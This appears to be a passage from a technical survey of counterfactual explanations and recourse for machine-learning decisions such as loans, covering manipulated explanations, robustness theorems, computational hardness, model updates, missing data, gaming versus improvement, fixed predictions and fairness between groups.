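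Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, measured how large such differences can become. They trained neural networks to be sensitive to one small, fixed shift of the input, then ran four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, with and without the shift. One dataset described violent crime in American communities, using 99 features. For communities without a Black majority, the average distance between the original input and Wachter's counterfactuals was 35.3 without the shift and 1.8 with it. Across the four methods and two datasets, they report that the shift reduced the average distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. The smaller reductions were mostly on German credit data, where the searches used only seven features. In one credit case, changing a man's age by half a year produced a counterfactual that required much smaller changes.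 Most of the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and the worst lost about three percentage points. A provider can exploit this sensitivity to favour one group while its explanations look even-handed to an auditor.

These figures show what was possible in 2021 with networks trained for the purpose, not how unstable an ordinary network is. In the paper's illustration on toy data, the searches on a conventionally trained network ended at the same minimum with and without the shift.

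Slack and colleagues also tested remedies, using Wachter's method on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly perturbed copy of the input shrank the reduction from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.2, but the network trained against this search was only 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary one. Random perturbation also makes the resulting counterfactual depend on the seed again. Searching over fewer features helped too, with little loss of accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also helped, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

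Another remedy is to keep counterfactuals close to real cases. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, plausible counterfactuals change less when the input changes slightly. In the loan example, too, if the bank filters out the pocket, it advises the two applicants to add $10,000 and $9,850, amounts as similar as the applicants' circumstances.

### Why no method can remove every jump

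For some models, even a perfect search without pockets has to jump. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved a theorem about attribution methods, which explain an output by giving every feature a number. They ask for two properties:

- **Recourse sensitivity:** if a person can reach a good enough outcome by changing the input by at most δ, the numbers point in the direction of such a change. Only the direction matters, not the length.
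- **Robustness:** the numbers vary continuously with the input, so that a tiny change in the input never makes them jump.

Under mild conditions, whatever counts as a good enough outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

The lender that approves short and long terms illustrates the proof. Suppose it approves terms of up to 24 months or at least 48, and applicants can change the term by at most 15 months. Rejected applicants with terms below 33 months can get approval only by shortening the loan, so the attribution must be negative. Those with terms above 39 months can get it only by lengthening the loan, so the attribution must be positive. From 33 to 39 months, either change works. An attribution that changes continuously with the term must be zero somewhere in that range. Zero amounts to advising an applicant to change nothing, when they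 could have got the loan by moving in either direction.

The theorem is about attributions, but it also applies to a counterfactual if one treats the list of changes, x′ − x, as the attribution. The closest counterfactual always points towards a good outcome if one is within reach, so it lacks continuity. With the same lender, an exact search would return a decrease to 24 months for someone at 35 months and an increase to 48 for someone at 37.

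Other methods give explanations that change continuously with the input, but they don't always give useful advice. SmoothGrad averages the model's slope over slightly perturbed copies of the input. For the model f(x) = x², its attribution is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, although moving either way from there would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in an example where a website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods all gave every pixel practically the same value. Following that advice would lighten or darken the whole picture and leave the contrast unchanged, whereas darkening only the background would have made the picture acceptable.

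The theorem shows only that the conflict occurs in some model, but a simple quadratic function is enough to produce it. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic feature. They also prove that if the model's score is continuous and the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved points never leaves it, the closest counterfactual is always unique and changes continuously with the input. The bank's original rule meets this condition because it approves everything on one side of a straight line, but the rule with the added pocket does not.

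The exact points where the answer jumps can be very rare. The loan-term example has only one, at 36 months, where both options are equally far away, but every applicant with a term between 35 and 37 months has a near neighbour who gets the opposite advice. In extreme cases, every possible input could lie close to such a point.

Fokkema and colleagues think that useful advice should take priority over continuity, but they suggest reconciling the two by returning a set of options instead of one. Applicants at 35 and 37 months would then both see 24 and 48. The survey describes a proof by Leofante and Potyka that, under certain assumptions, similar inputs get sets that contain similar counterfactuals.

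### Three kinds of stability

An applicant also needs to know what happens if she follows the bank's advice only approximately. She may save more than the bank suggested, and she will be older by the time she has done it. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues formalize the assumptions she is likely to make as three conditions. Let t be the score needed for approval, x the original input, x′ the counterfactual and z any other input. The vectors l and u give the lower and upper limits for each feature.

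- **Monotonicity** in a feature j means that raising the feature further does no harm: f(x′ + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e_j is a step of one unit in that feature alone.
- **Stability of the counterfactual** means that x′ lies strictly inside a box of approved inputs: there are limits l < x′ < u such that f(z) ≥ t for all z between l and u.
- **Stability around the input** means that the same change works for similar people: there are limits l < x < u such that f(z) < t ≤ f(z + x′ − x) for all z between l and u.

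The table below applies them to four pieces of advice for the applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. It uses the model with the pocket and gives all figures in thousands of dollars.

| Advised increase in balance | Would saving more be safe? | Box around the counterfactual | Box around the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | No | None | None |
| 0.75 | No | Income 49.8 to 50.2, balance 4.5 to 5 | Income 49.8 to 50.2, balance 3.75 to 4.25 |
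| 10 | Yes | None | None |
| 11 | Yes | Income above 49, balance above 14.5 | Income 49 to 55, balance 3.5 to 4.5 |

The advice to add $500 fails on every count. If the applicant saves $1,500, she loses the approval and does not regain it until she has saved $10,000. The advice to add $10,000 has no box either, because it takes her exactly to the boundary, where the slightest fall in her income would mean a refusal. Any search that stops at the nearest possible point has this problem, even with the bank's original rule. Adding $11,000 leaves room for her income to fall by up to $2,000 if she saves the full amount, or by up to $1,000 if she saves $500 less.

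In the second row, the counterfactual in the middle of the pocket is stable by definition, but only while her income stays within $200 of its present level. If a model's score is continuous, every point above the threshold has some box around it, however tiny, so knowing that a box exists is not enough. Günther and colleagues therefore want providers to state the size of the region.

A program can read these boxes off a decision tree. Each leaf covers a range of values for each feature, so the leaf containing the counterfactual is a box of approved inputs. To get the box around the applicant, the program shifts that leaf back by the advised change and keeps the part that overlaps her own leaf. A random forest has no single leaf to read off. Günther and colleagues show a counterfactual that is neither monotone nor stable, using a forest of 20 trees trained on Californian income data.

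### What makes an explanation informative

The applicant who receives one sentence about her balance does not know whether there is a box around it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what she can conclude about the model's behaviour elsewhere. They start from her background knowledge, which they represent as a class F of models that the bank might be using, such as all decision trees. The decision narrows this class in one way and the explanation in another:

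- F_predict contains the models in F that give her the same score as the real one.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct.

We then draw n other people at random and list the scores that each model would give them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain can produce fewer distinct lists for these people than F_predict. Otherwise it is uninformative, because for practically every sample the explanation rules out none of the possible lists.

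Requiring an explanation to rule out some possible scores for other people is stronger than requiring it to be faithful to the model or to rule out some models. An explanation that repeats the decision is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing. In a decision tree, the score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that it is zero for an applicant rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's own values, but any combination of scores for other people is still possible.

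How much a recipient can infer about nearby cases from a counterfactual depends on whether they know it is the closest one to the original input. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets the other output. A strong counterfactual also comes with a guarantee that no such input lies closer to the original. Practical search programs normally provide only weak ones.

**Weak counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex.** This part of the theorem covers decision trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions, all of which can fit any finite set of points. For any model in one of these classes that agrees with the decision on the applicant, the class also contains a second model that gives the n other people the same scores, gives the applicant her real score and approves the counterfactual. The explanation is correct for this second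 model, so it does not rule out those scores for the other people. The argument works because the other people almost never match the counterfactual exactly, and the model need not treat nearby points the same way.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously. A real bank records whole dollars and categories, so somebody could match the counterfactual exactly, and the explanation would then give the model's decision for that person. Such matches are rare when there are many features.

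**Weak counterfactuals are informative if the recipient knows that the model is a shallow tree.** A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and the counterfactual takes up one of them. With K = 2, the four leaves are just enough for outputs to alternate along a line of four people that starts at the applicant and runs in the direction opposite to the counterfactual: the applicant is refused, the second person approved, the third refused and the fourth approved. Each person needs a separate leaf, because a leaf containing two of them would also contain everyone in between. The counterfactual, an approval on the applicant's other side, would need a fifth leaf, so the explanation rules this pattern out.

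The information gained this way can be slight. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so the proof rules out a pattern that alternates among 1,023 other people. That counts as informative but is of little use to someone planning her savings. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

**Weak counterfactuals are informative if the score cannot change too fast and the recipient learns the score.** A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If the threshold is zero and the counterfactual's score is f(x′), the model must approve every point closer to x′ than

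f(x′) / L

because the score cannot fall to zero over a shorter distance. This distance is a safe radius around the counterfactual.

Suppose the bank rescales its original rule so that the score is 0.05 × (0.5 × income + balance − 39), capped at −1 and 1, with approval at zero or above. The score then changes by at most 0.05 for each $1,000 of total change in income and balance. A counterfactual with a balance of $18,000 scores 0.2, so the safe radius is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, or $4,000. The applicant would still get the loan with any balance above $14,000, or if her income and balance together fell short of the counterfactual by less than $4,000. She can work this out from the score and the slope limit without seeing the rule. She also knows that the advice doesn't lead into a narrow pocket like the one in the flexible model, because the middle of that pocket is $200 of income from its edge, and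 with this slope limit no point in it could score more than 0.01, well below 0.2.

Guaranteeing a radius requires both the score and a limit on the slope. If the score is unknown, the radius could be arbitrarily small, and it is zero at a balance of exactly $14,000. Even a high score guarantees nothing about neighbouring points unless the slope is limited. Trees and forests have no such limit because their scores jump at every split.

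**Strong counterfactuals are informative even for complex models.** If no approved input is closer to the applicant than x′, the model refuses everyone who is closer. Without the explanation, the applicant could not have known the model's output for those people. Under the bank's original rule and Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual is an income of 54 and a balance of 12, about 8.9 from the applicant. The applicant can conclude that the bank would also refuse someone with an income of 56 and a balance of 10, who is about 8.5 away.

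The guarantee covers refusals near the applicant but not approvals near the counterfactual, which matter more to someone trying to follow the advice. In the flexible model, a solver could prove that the $500 counterfactual is the closest one. From that proof, the applicant could conclude only that the bank refuses everyone within $500 of her. She would not learn that it also refuses people just beyond the pocket.

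Many banks prefer to give advice about a single feature, such as the smallest increase in balance that would change the decision. Günther and colleagues show that such an explanation is also uninformative for complex models, even with a proof that no smaller change to any single feature would work. The proof covers only people who differ from the applicant in exactly one feature, and in a continuous population there are practically no such people.

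Collecting more counterfactual explanations does not help an auditor if the model class can fit any finite set of points. Such a class can fit a thousand explanations as well as one, so an auditor who has read the explanations sent to a thousand applicants still cannot rule out any behaviour towards the next applicant.

Information about stability does help. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of box is informative about continuous models, since other people can fall inside the box. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because the points reached by raising one feature form a line, and a random person has no chance of lying on it. Their proof that unstable counterfactuals are uninformative applies to weak counterfactuals, which don't guarantee the recipient that the point is the closest.

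### The cost of proving that a counterfactual is closest

Finding a counterfactual takes only one input that gets the desired output, but proving that it is the closest means showing that no other input within that distance gets that output. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible inputs, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number.

The nearest counterfactual is easier to compute for some models than for others. In a single decision tree, each approved leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so a program can calculate the nearest point in each box and keep the closest. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 such calculations. In a random forest, the output depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches. Two hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8²⁰⁰ combinations. No input can reach most of these combinations, but a program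 still has to determine which ones are possible.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results. For single linear classifiers and single trees, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for sums of trees, it is NP-hard. This means that a method that was always fast would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even combining several linear classifiers makes the problem hard. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous features, there is a fast algorithm for Euclidean distance but not for the sum of absolute changes.

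Finding an answer that is provably close to the best is also hard. For yes-or-no features, Artelt and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm for Wachter's objective can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs encode a logical puzzle in the model, so that a guaranteed approximation would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

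These results describe the hardest cases, which a bank's model may never resemble. They also mostly assume discrete features, and Artelt and colleagues say that much less is known about continuous ones. Exact solvers work for certain models, and heuristic searches often return useful counterfactuals. The researchers suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties when finding the best one takes too much computation. An applicant who receives such a counterfactual also needs other information about the model, such as its depth, a limit on its slope along with a score, or a stability region.

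### How far the worst-case results reach

The theorem about weak counterfactuals covers every model that fits the explanation, including absurd ones that no bank would use. The experiments on justified counterfactuals described earlier give some evidence that real models are mostly well behaved, since most results were connected to real cases even for inputs chosen to be difficult. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what a recipient can be certain of, not how often she would be wrong.

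Günther and colleagues do not consider such explanations wrong, and they accept them as useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional false conclusion does little damage. They are concerned about high-risk decisions, where people expect to be able to rely on what they infer. They regard their results as broad in that setting. The limits apply to honest and dishonest providers alike, and better wording cannot supply information that the explanation lacks. The results cover only tabular data, and they leave text and language models to future work.

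People can also disagree about which F to use. If the bank discloses that its model is a tree of depth three, the previously uninformative sentence becomes informative, although neither the model nor the sentence has changed. Most people also have expectations about how banks behave. Someone who has seen many lending models, for example, may reasonably expect that if $10,000 more is enough, $11,000 more will be too. The framework ignores these expectations because it counts only behaviour that the recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future research.

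## Advice that fails when the person follows it

Suppose the bank uses its original rule, without the stray pocket, and tells the loan applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She takes two years to save the other $10,000. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on more recent loans, and the threshold rises from 39 to 40. She reapplies with a score of 0.5 × 50 + 14 = 39, and the bank refuses her again.

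A balance of $15,000 would have got her the loan. To reach it, she would have had to save $11,000 instead of $10,000, or 10% more. But when the bank wrote its letter, nobody knew whether the threshold would rise by one point or by three. It could also have fallen, making the extra saving unnecessary.

### Why the model is different when she returns

Banks retrain their models regularly, partly because new applicants differ from earlier ones, which researchers call data shift. Even without new data, retraining the same neural network from different random starting weights produces a different model. Models can be about equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose the bank's analysts have a second rule, as accurate as the first, that approves applicants when 0.7 × income + 0.5 × balance reaches 43. The applicant scores 37, so she would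 be refused under this rule too, and she would need a balance of $16,000 to be approved. If the bank switches to this rule while she is saving, her $14,000 will not be enough.

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, describe a bank that decides on applicants by majority vote among three models. If two models refuse an applicant and one approves, the bank refuses, but advice computed for one of the refusing models may not change the other's decision. Their method chooses the decision and the advice together. It searches for a group of models that agree about the applicant and whose counterfactuals all work on every model in the group.

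Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often advice fails for these reasons. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, computed counterfactuals for each network, and tested them on 200 altered versions of that network. The eight kinds of alteration included new starting weights, resampled training data, different architectures and small random changes to the parameters. Retraining on resampled data changed 4.9% of test predictions on average. But on HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit, only 52% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid, averaged over the eight kinds of alteration.

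After a model is updated, counterfactuals fail much more often than predictions change, because the search for the smallest change to the input stops just past the decision boundary. If an update is equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of these counterfactuals fail, even if the movement is tiny.

### Buying a margin

Robust methods look for a counterfactual that a whole set of possible models would approve. In the strictest version, the program solves

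minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ that every model in the set approves

If the set contains only the bank's two rules, the smallest sufficient balance is $16,000, because it scores 41 under the first rule and exactly 43 under the second. ROAR, an early method of this kind, uses the set of all linear models whose coefficients are close to the current ones. For nonlinear models, it uses a linear approximation around the input, and that approximation can be wrong. On wine-quality data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that only 73% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid even before the model changed.

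Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use the models whose training loss is within a small amount ε of the best one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights, θ. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x′ is

θ·x′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the training loss grows as the weights move away from θ. The counterfactual has to clear the threshold even after this subtraction, so the square root is the margin. It is large where the training data leave the weights uncertain. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer.

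Other methods put an interval around each parameter. Suppose the bank's weight for income may drift between 0.49 and 0.51, and its weight for balance between 0.98 and 1.02. The least favourable rule requires 0.49 × 50 + 0.98 × balance to reach 39, so a balance of $14,800 is safe for every rule within the intervals. It is no longer safe if the threshold rises to 40, because the intervals cover only the weights. RNCE gives this kind of guarantee for neural networks.

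Probabilistic methods test a sample of models. APΔS makes 1,378 random changes to a network's parameters and checks the counterfactual on each altered network. If more than 0.5% of such changes made the counterfactual fail, the chance of no failures in 1,378 tries would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.1%. BetaRCE samples whole models from a range the engineer defines. Kostrzewa and Zięba gave it 32 retrained models and required 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models would approve. All 32 have to approve to meet that requirement, because with a uniform prior, 32 approvals give a lower bound of 91% and 31 give only 86%.

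RobX scores random points near the counterfactual instead of representing model changes. It requires the points' average score, minus the standard deviation, to exceed a threshold. If the counterfactual fails this test, RobX moves it towards a real case that passes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) objects that the method assumes well-calibrated scores, needs careful tuning for each dataset, and doesn't give a probability that the advice will still work.

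The table shows some of Kostrzewa and Zięba's results. "Survived" is the average share of counterfactuals that stayed valid after the model changed, and distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
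| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% | 1.554 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 1.571 |
| RobX | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |

On HELOC, the RobX counterfactuals almost always survived, but they required 2.2 times as much change as Wachter's, a far larger increase than the 10% in the loan example. On the same data, however, APΔS found counterfactuals that required less change than Wachter's and were much more durable. On the breast cancer data, it did worse than Wachter's method and returned nothing for almost 10% of the cases. The difference between the datasets may be partly because APΔS estimates the size of parameter changes from trial updates, and its estimate was about six times as large on HELOC as on the breast cancer data, which would force a wider margin.

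A guarantee that covers small parameter changes also gives little assurance that a counterfactual will survive retraining. On the breast cancer data, the APΔS counterfactuals survived 94% of small parameter changes but only 11% of retrainings from new starting weights. Extending the guarantee to larger changes is difficult because two networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set the size of the changes to match the differences between independently trained networks, APΔS found no counterfactual for any input in a small test. RNCE performed well under retraining, but they attribute this to how they retrained the models, not to RNCE's guarantee.

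A person may have to change even more when one piece of advice has to satisfy many models. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) treats the search for such advice as a game in which one player proposes a change within a fixed limit and the other shifts weight to the models that score it worst. On German credit data, with 24 linear models and a limit of two standard deviations of total change, a single model could be satisfied in 92.5% of cases on average. For 64.4% of applicants, each model could be satisfied by some change, not necessarily the same one, and for 57.2% one change satisfied all 24. With a limit of five standard deviations, the method succeeded for 99.7%.

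Advice that works on every model in the set can still fail on a model outside it. In another test on the German data, Jabbari searched for the closest point that 12 neural networks would all approve. The search succeeded for 94% of applicants, but none of the points it found were approved by all of 50 further networks. Jabbari's own method, which uses the budget to raise the lowest score, had a 20% success rate on all 50. For linear models, whether Jabbari's method or *ElliCE* did better depended on the dataset. On unseen models, *ElliCE* succeeded for 99% of applicants in one credit dataset and Jabbari's method for none. On the German data with a budget of five, *ElliCE* succeeded for 27% and Jabbari's method for 99%.

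The bank could also bear the risk itself. Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender honours even if its model has changed. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) leave open whether this is the right approach, but they read it as an admission that advice may be useless without such a guarantee. An expiry date on the promise would limit the bank's risk.

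### When part of the file is missing

Suppose the bank has lost the record of the applicant's balance and uses its customers' average, $8,000, instead. Its program calculates that she needs $6,000 more. She saves that amount, reaches $10,000 and scores only 35. The counterfactual, a balance of $14,000, is valid, but the advised increase was calculated from the wrong balance. Stating the target instead of the amount to add would prevent this error, but it would not help if the missing figure were her income. If the bank assumed $50,000 and she earned $46,000, a balance of $14,000 would give her a score of 37.

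In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) tested ten methods on inputs with missing values. They deleted one to three values from each input, filled the gaps with standard techniques, and applied the advised change to the true input. With one value missing, the median success rate was 86% for robust methods and 71% for the others. With three missing, the rates were 70% and 59%. A routine validity check would have missed most of these failures, because every method except Wachter's always returned a valid counterfactual for the filled-in input.

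The success of the advice depended on how the gaps were filled. On data from a power plant, with two of four values missing, RNCE's advice worked in 65% of cases when the program estimated the values from similar inputs, and in 30% when it used averages. ARMIN, a method designed for incomplete inputs, looks for a change that works for several plausible guesses at once. Its advice worked in 75% of cases on the same data, compared with 53% for RNCE when both filled gaps the same way, but its counterfactuals were the least plausible of all the methods. Leofante and colleagues deleted values at random, whereas real applicants may leave out figures that would count against them, in which case average values would be too favourable.

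### One change brings others

People usually can't change one feature of their lives and keep everything else the same. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment. To put numbers on their example, suppose a lender approves applicants when income in thousands of dollars + 3 × years in the current job reaches 65. Someone who earns $50,000 after three years in her job scores 59, so the lender tells her she needs an income of $56,000. If she finds a new job at that salary, her years of employment drop to zero and her score falls to 56. If she stays for another year and gets a $3,000 raise, she scores 53 + 12 = 65 and gets the loan with half the advised increase.

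The explanation left out length of employment because that feature didn't have to change, so she had no way of knowing that she should protect it. Karimi and colleagues' guarantee for advice about single features does not cover her case, because changing jobs affects another input of the model.

People also rarely hit a target exactly. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* calls this noisy execution and lists methods that guard against it, some with certainty and others with a stated probability. A stability region would show the applicant how far she can miss the target and still be approved. Overshooting can be harmful even without a stray pocket in the model's decisions. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model might learn that people who have spent two to four years in their job are good borrowers and that those who have stayed five or more are not. If the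 lender advises someone to stay until she reaches two years, she could still be rejected if she waits until she reaches five to reapply.

### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

The loan applicant could reach $14,000 more quickly by borrowing $10,000 from her brother, then return the money a week after applying. The bank's model would approve her, although she would be no more likely to repay the loan. Researchers call this "gaming" and use "improvement" for a change that makes the person a better borrower. An ordinary counterfactual doesn't distinguish between the two.

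This matters to honest applicants too, because the bank retrains its model on data from earlier applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens software engineers with a model favouring people who have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes someone a better engineer, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a sign of existing skill. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active and many of them use tools that automatically generate fake activity, activity no longer indicates skill. The retrained model then gives it no weight, and the company rejects the people who followed its advice.

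König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model would also accept everyone whom the original model would accept, however many people have acted on the advice. They prove that if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail this condition in only two ways.

**The advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome.** For example, a psychiatric clinic might score a patient's general record and a quick examination that day, with higher scores meaning safer, and grant day leave when the two scores add up to at least zero. The clinic tells a patient with a record score of −1 and an examination score of 0 that an examination score of 1 would be enough. If patients learn to give better answers, the examination reveals less about them, and a retrained model gives more weight to the general record. The clinic then refuses everyone with a negative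 record score who followed the advice, because the advice put them exactly on the boundary and even a small shift in weight is enough to change the decision.

**The advice depends on an effect, even if it tells people to change a cause.** In another of König and colleagues' examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and they tend to lack a personal quality that a degree doesn't supply. If they all take a degree, about 18% of them become qualified, but they look the same as other graduates in the data. Once they make up a fifth of the retraining data, the new model rejects all graduates.

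The researchers compared ordinary counterfactual explanations with two alternatives:

- **Causal recourse** gives the cheapest action after which the model will probably approve, with side effects taken into account.
- **Improvement-focused recourse** gives the cheapest action after which the person will probably be qualified.

In a simulation by König and colleagues based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. The rate didn't change for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, in this or any other setting the researchers tested. The simulation was a harsh test because every rejected applicant followed the advice, these applicants supplied a third of the retraining data, and the researchers had made effects easier to change than causes. A bank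 with few returning applicants would probably see a smaller drop. König and colleagues still advise against standard counterfactual and causal recourse, and recommend only advice that improves a person's qualification. To give such advice, a bank needs to know what causes people to repay, and the researchers acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rare.

### Advice that nobody could follow

Some advice fails before the person has begun. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that make a suggested change look more practical than it is:

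1. **Each change in a feature corresponds to an action.** "Increase your income" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, and these have different consequences.
2. **The training data are enough to compare features.** Feature scales taken from the data don't show which change is harder for this applicant.
3. **The decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life.** Staying in a job to qualify for a loan might mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere.
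4. **The model is stable and monotonic and has only two outcomes.** A real lender also sets an interest rate, and the way to get an expensive loan may differ from the way to get a cheap one.

To learn more about what each applicant can do, a lender would have to ask about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues regard this as a paradox, since advice meant to respect her autonomy would require her to give up some privacy.

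Some limits apply to everyone, however, and need no personal questions. Age only increases. Nobody can be both married and single. Someone whose account history grows by two years also becomes two years older. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, use such limits to find people for whom nothing would help. They say that a person has a fixed prediction if no possible action changes the model's refusal. Their test, recourse verification, works as follows:

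1. Write down the limits on how features can change, including links between features.
2. Start with the person's current features. Ask a solver for the smallest permitted change, record the resulting point, and exclude that change from the next search.
3. Repeat until the solver proves that no permitted change remains. The recorded points are the person's reachable set.
4. Run the model on every point in the set. If it approves one, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the prediction is fixed.

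If the program runs out of time before completing the reachable set and hasn't found an approval, it reports that the result is inconclusive. To save time, it separately processes features that don't affect each other, then combines the results. The reachable set doesn't depend on the model, so an engineer can build it once and use it to test many models.

An accurate model can produce fixed predictions, which a person cannot change. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Each answer can change from no to yes but never back, so an applicant with two yeses can no longer change either one. Among 42 such applicants, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid, so the most accurate model refuses the whole group. None of them can change that decision, including the 15 who would have repaid.

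Kothari and colleagues ran the test on three credit datasets and compared it with DiCE. All figures in the table are shares of the applicants the model refused.

| Dataset | Model | No action helps | DiCE proposes an impossible change | DiCE finds nothing although an action exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| HELOC | Boosted trees | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
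| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German credit | Boosted trees | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German credit | Random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Boosted trees | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

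A second method, AR, which handles only linear models, proposed impossible changes to 2.2% of refused applicants on the German data and to about 41% on each of the other two datasets. Both methods can enforce simple limits, such as a ban on lowering someone's age, but not limits that link several features. When Kothari and colleagues ran AR on HELOC and specified only which features can't decrease and which must be whole numbers, it appeared to find recourse for about 99% of the refused applicants, although 22% had none.

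An impossible proposal does more harm than an empty result, because the applicant may spend months on it. An impossible change can also be hard to spot among several others, and with boosted trees on HELOC, about 27% of people received advice that changed five or more features at once. An engineer can at least see when a result is empty, though not why. In the same experiment, DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of refused applicants, although about half of those applicants did have a possible action.

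Engineers can often reduce the number of fixed predictions without losing accuracy. On HELOC, the random forest and the boosted trees were about equally accurate, but the forest left 31% of refused applicants without recourse, compared with 22% for the boosted trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat model multiplicity as an opportunity because when many models perform equally well, a deployer can choose among them on other grounds.

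The test works only for features with a finite number of values, so the researchers had to divide incomes and similar amounts into ranges. It also covers only the limits on change that apply to everyone, and real applicants face more. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding models that leave some people no way to change the decision, not for certifying that a model is safe.

Testing one person at a time can also miss people who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, cite a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill they were. Their method searches for the largest box of feature values in which no possible person can change their prediction. It relies on Farkas' lemma, the theorem that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination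 of them gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The method looks for a box together with a contradiction proving that no action by anyone in the box would succeed. It needs only the model and a description of who might apply, not personal data, and it takes seconds on real-world datasets. It handles only linear classifiers, including logistic regression and some rule-based models.

### Unequal recourse between groups

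A bank may refuse the same share of applicants from two groups and still require much more of one group. Suppose refused applicants in the first group typically score 37 and need another $2,000 in savings to be approved, while those in the second typically score 29 and need another $10,000. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference.

Jabbari measured gaps in success rates between groups for advice that has to satisfy 24 linear models. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap between people under 40 and people aged 40 or older was 36.7 percentage points with a budget of 5 and 19.6 points with a budget of 10. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the gap between women and men grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. One likely reason is that very few people in either group succeed with a tiny budget, and a slightly larger one first helps those who were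 already close to succeeding. The gaps were generally larger than for advice that had to satisfy only one model, but the estimates are often imprecise.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) proposes building fairness into the search for counterfactuals, and measures it in two ways. Equal effectiveness means the advice leads to approval for the same share of each group, and equal choice of recourse means each group has a similar number of options that work. The paper's program learns by trial and error to find counterfactuals that do well on both measures. It can also aim to give similar individuals similar advice.

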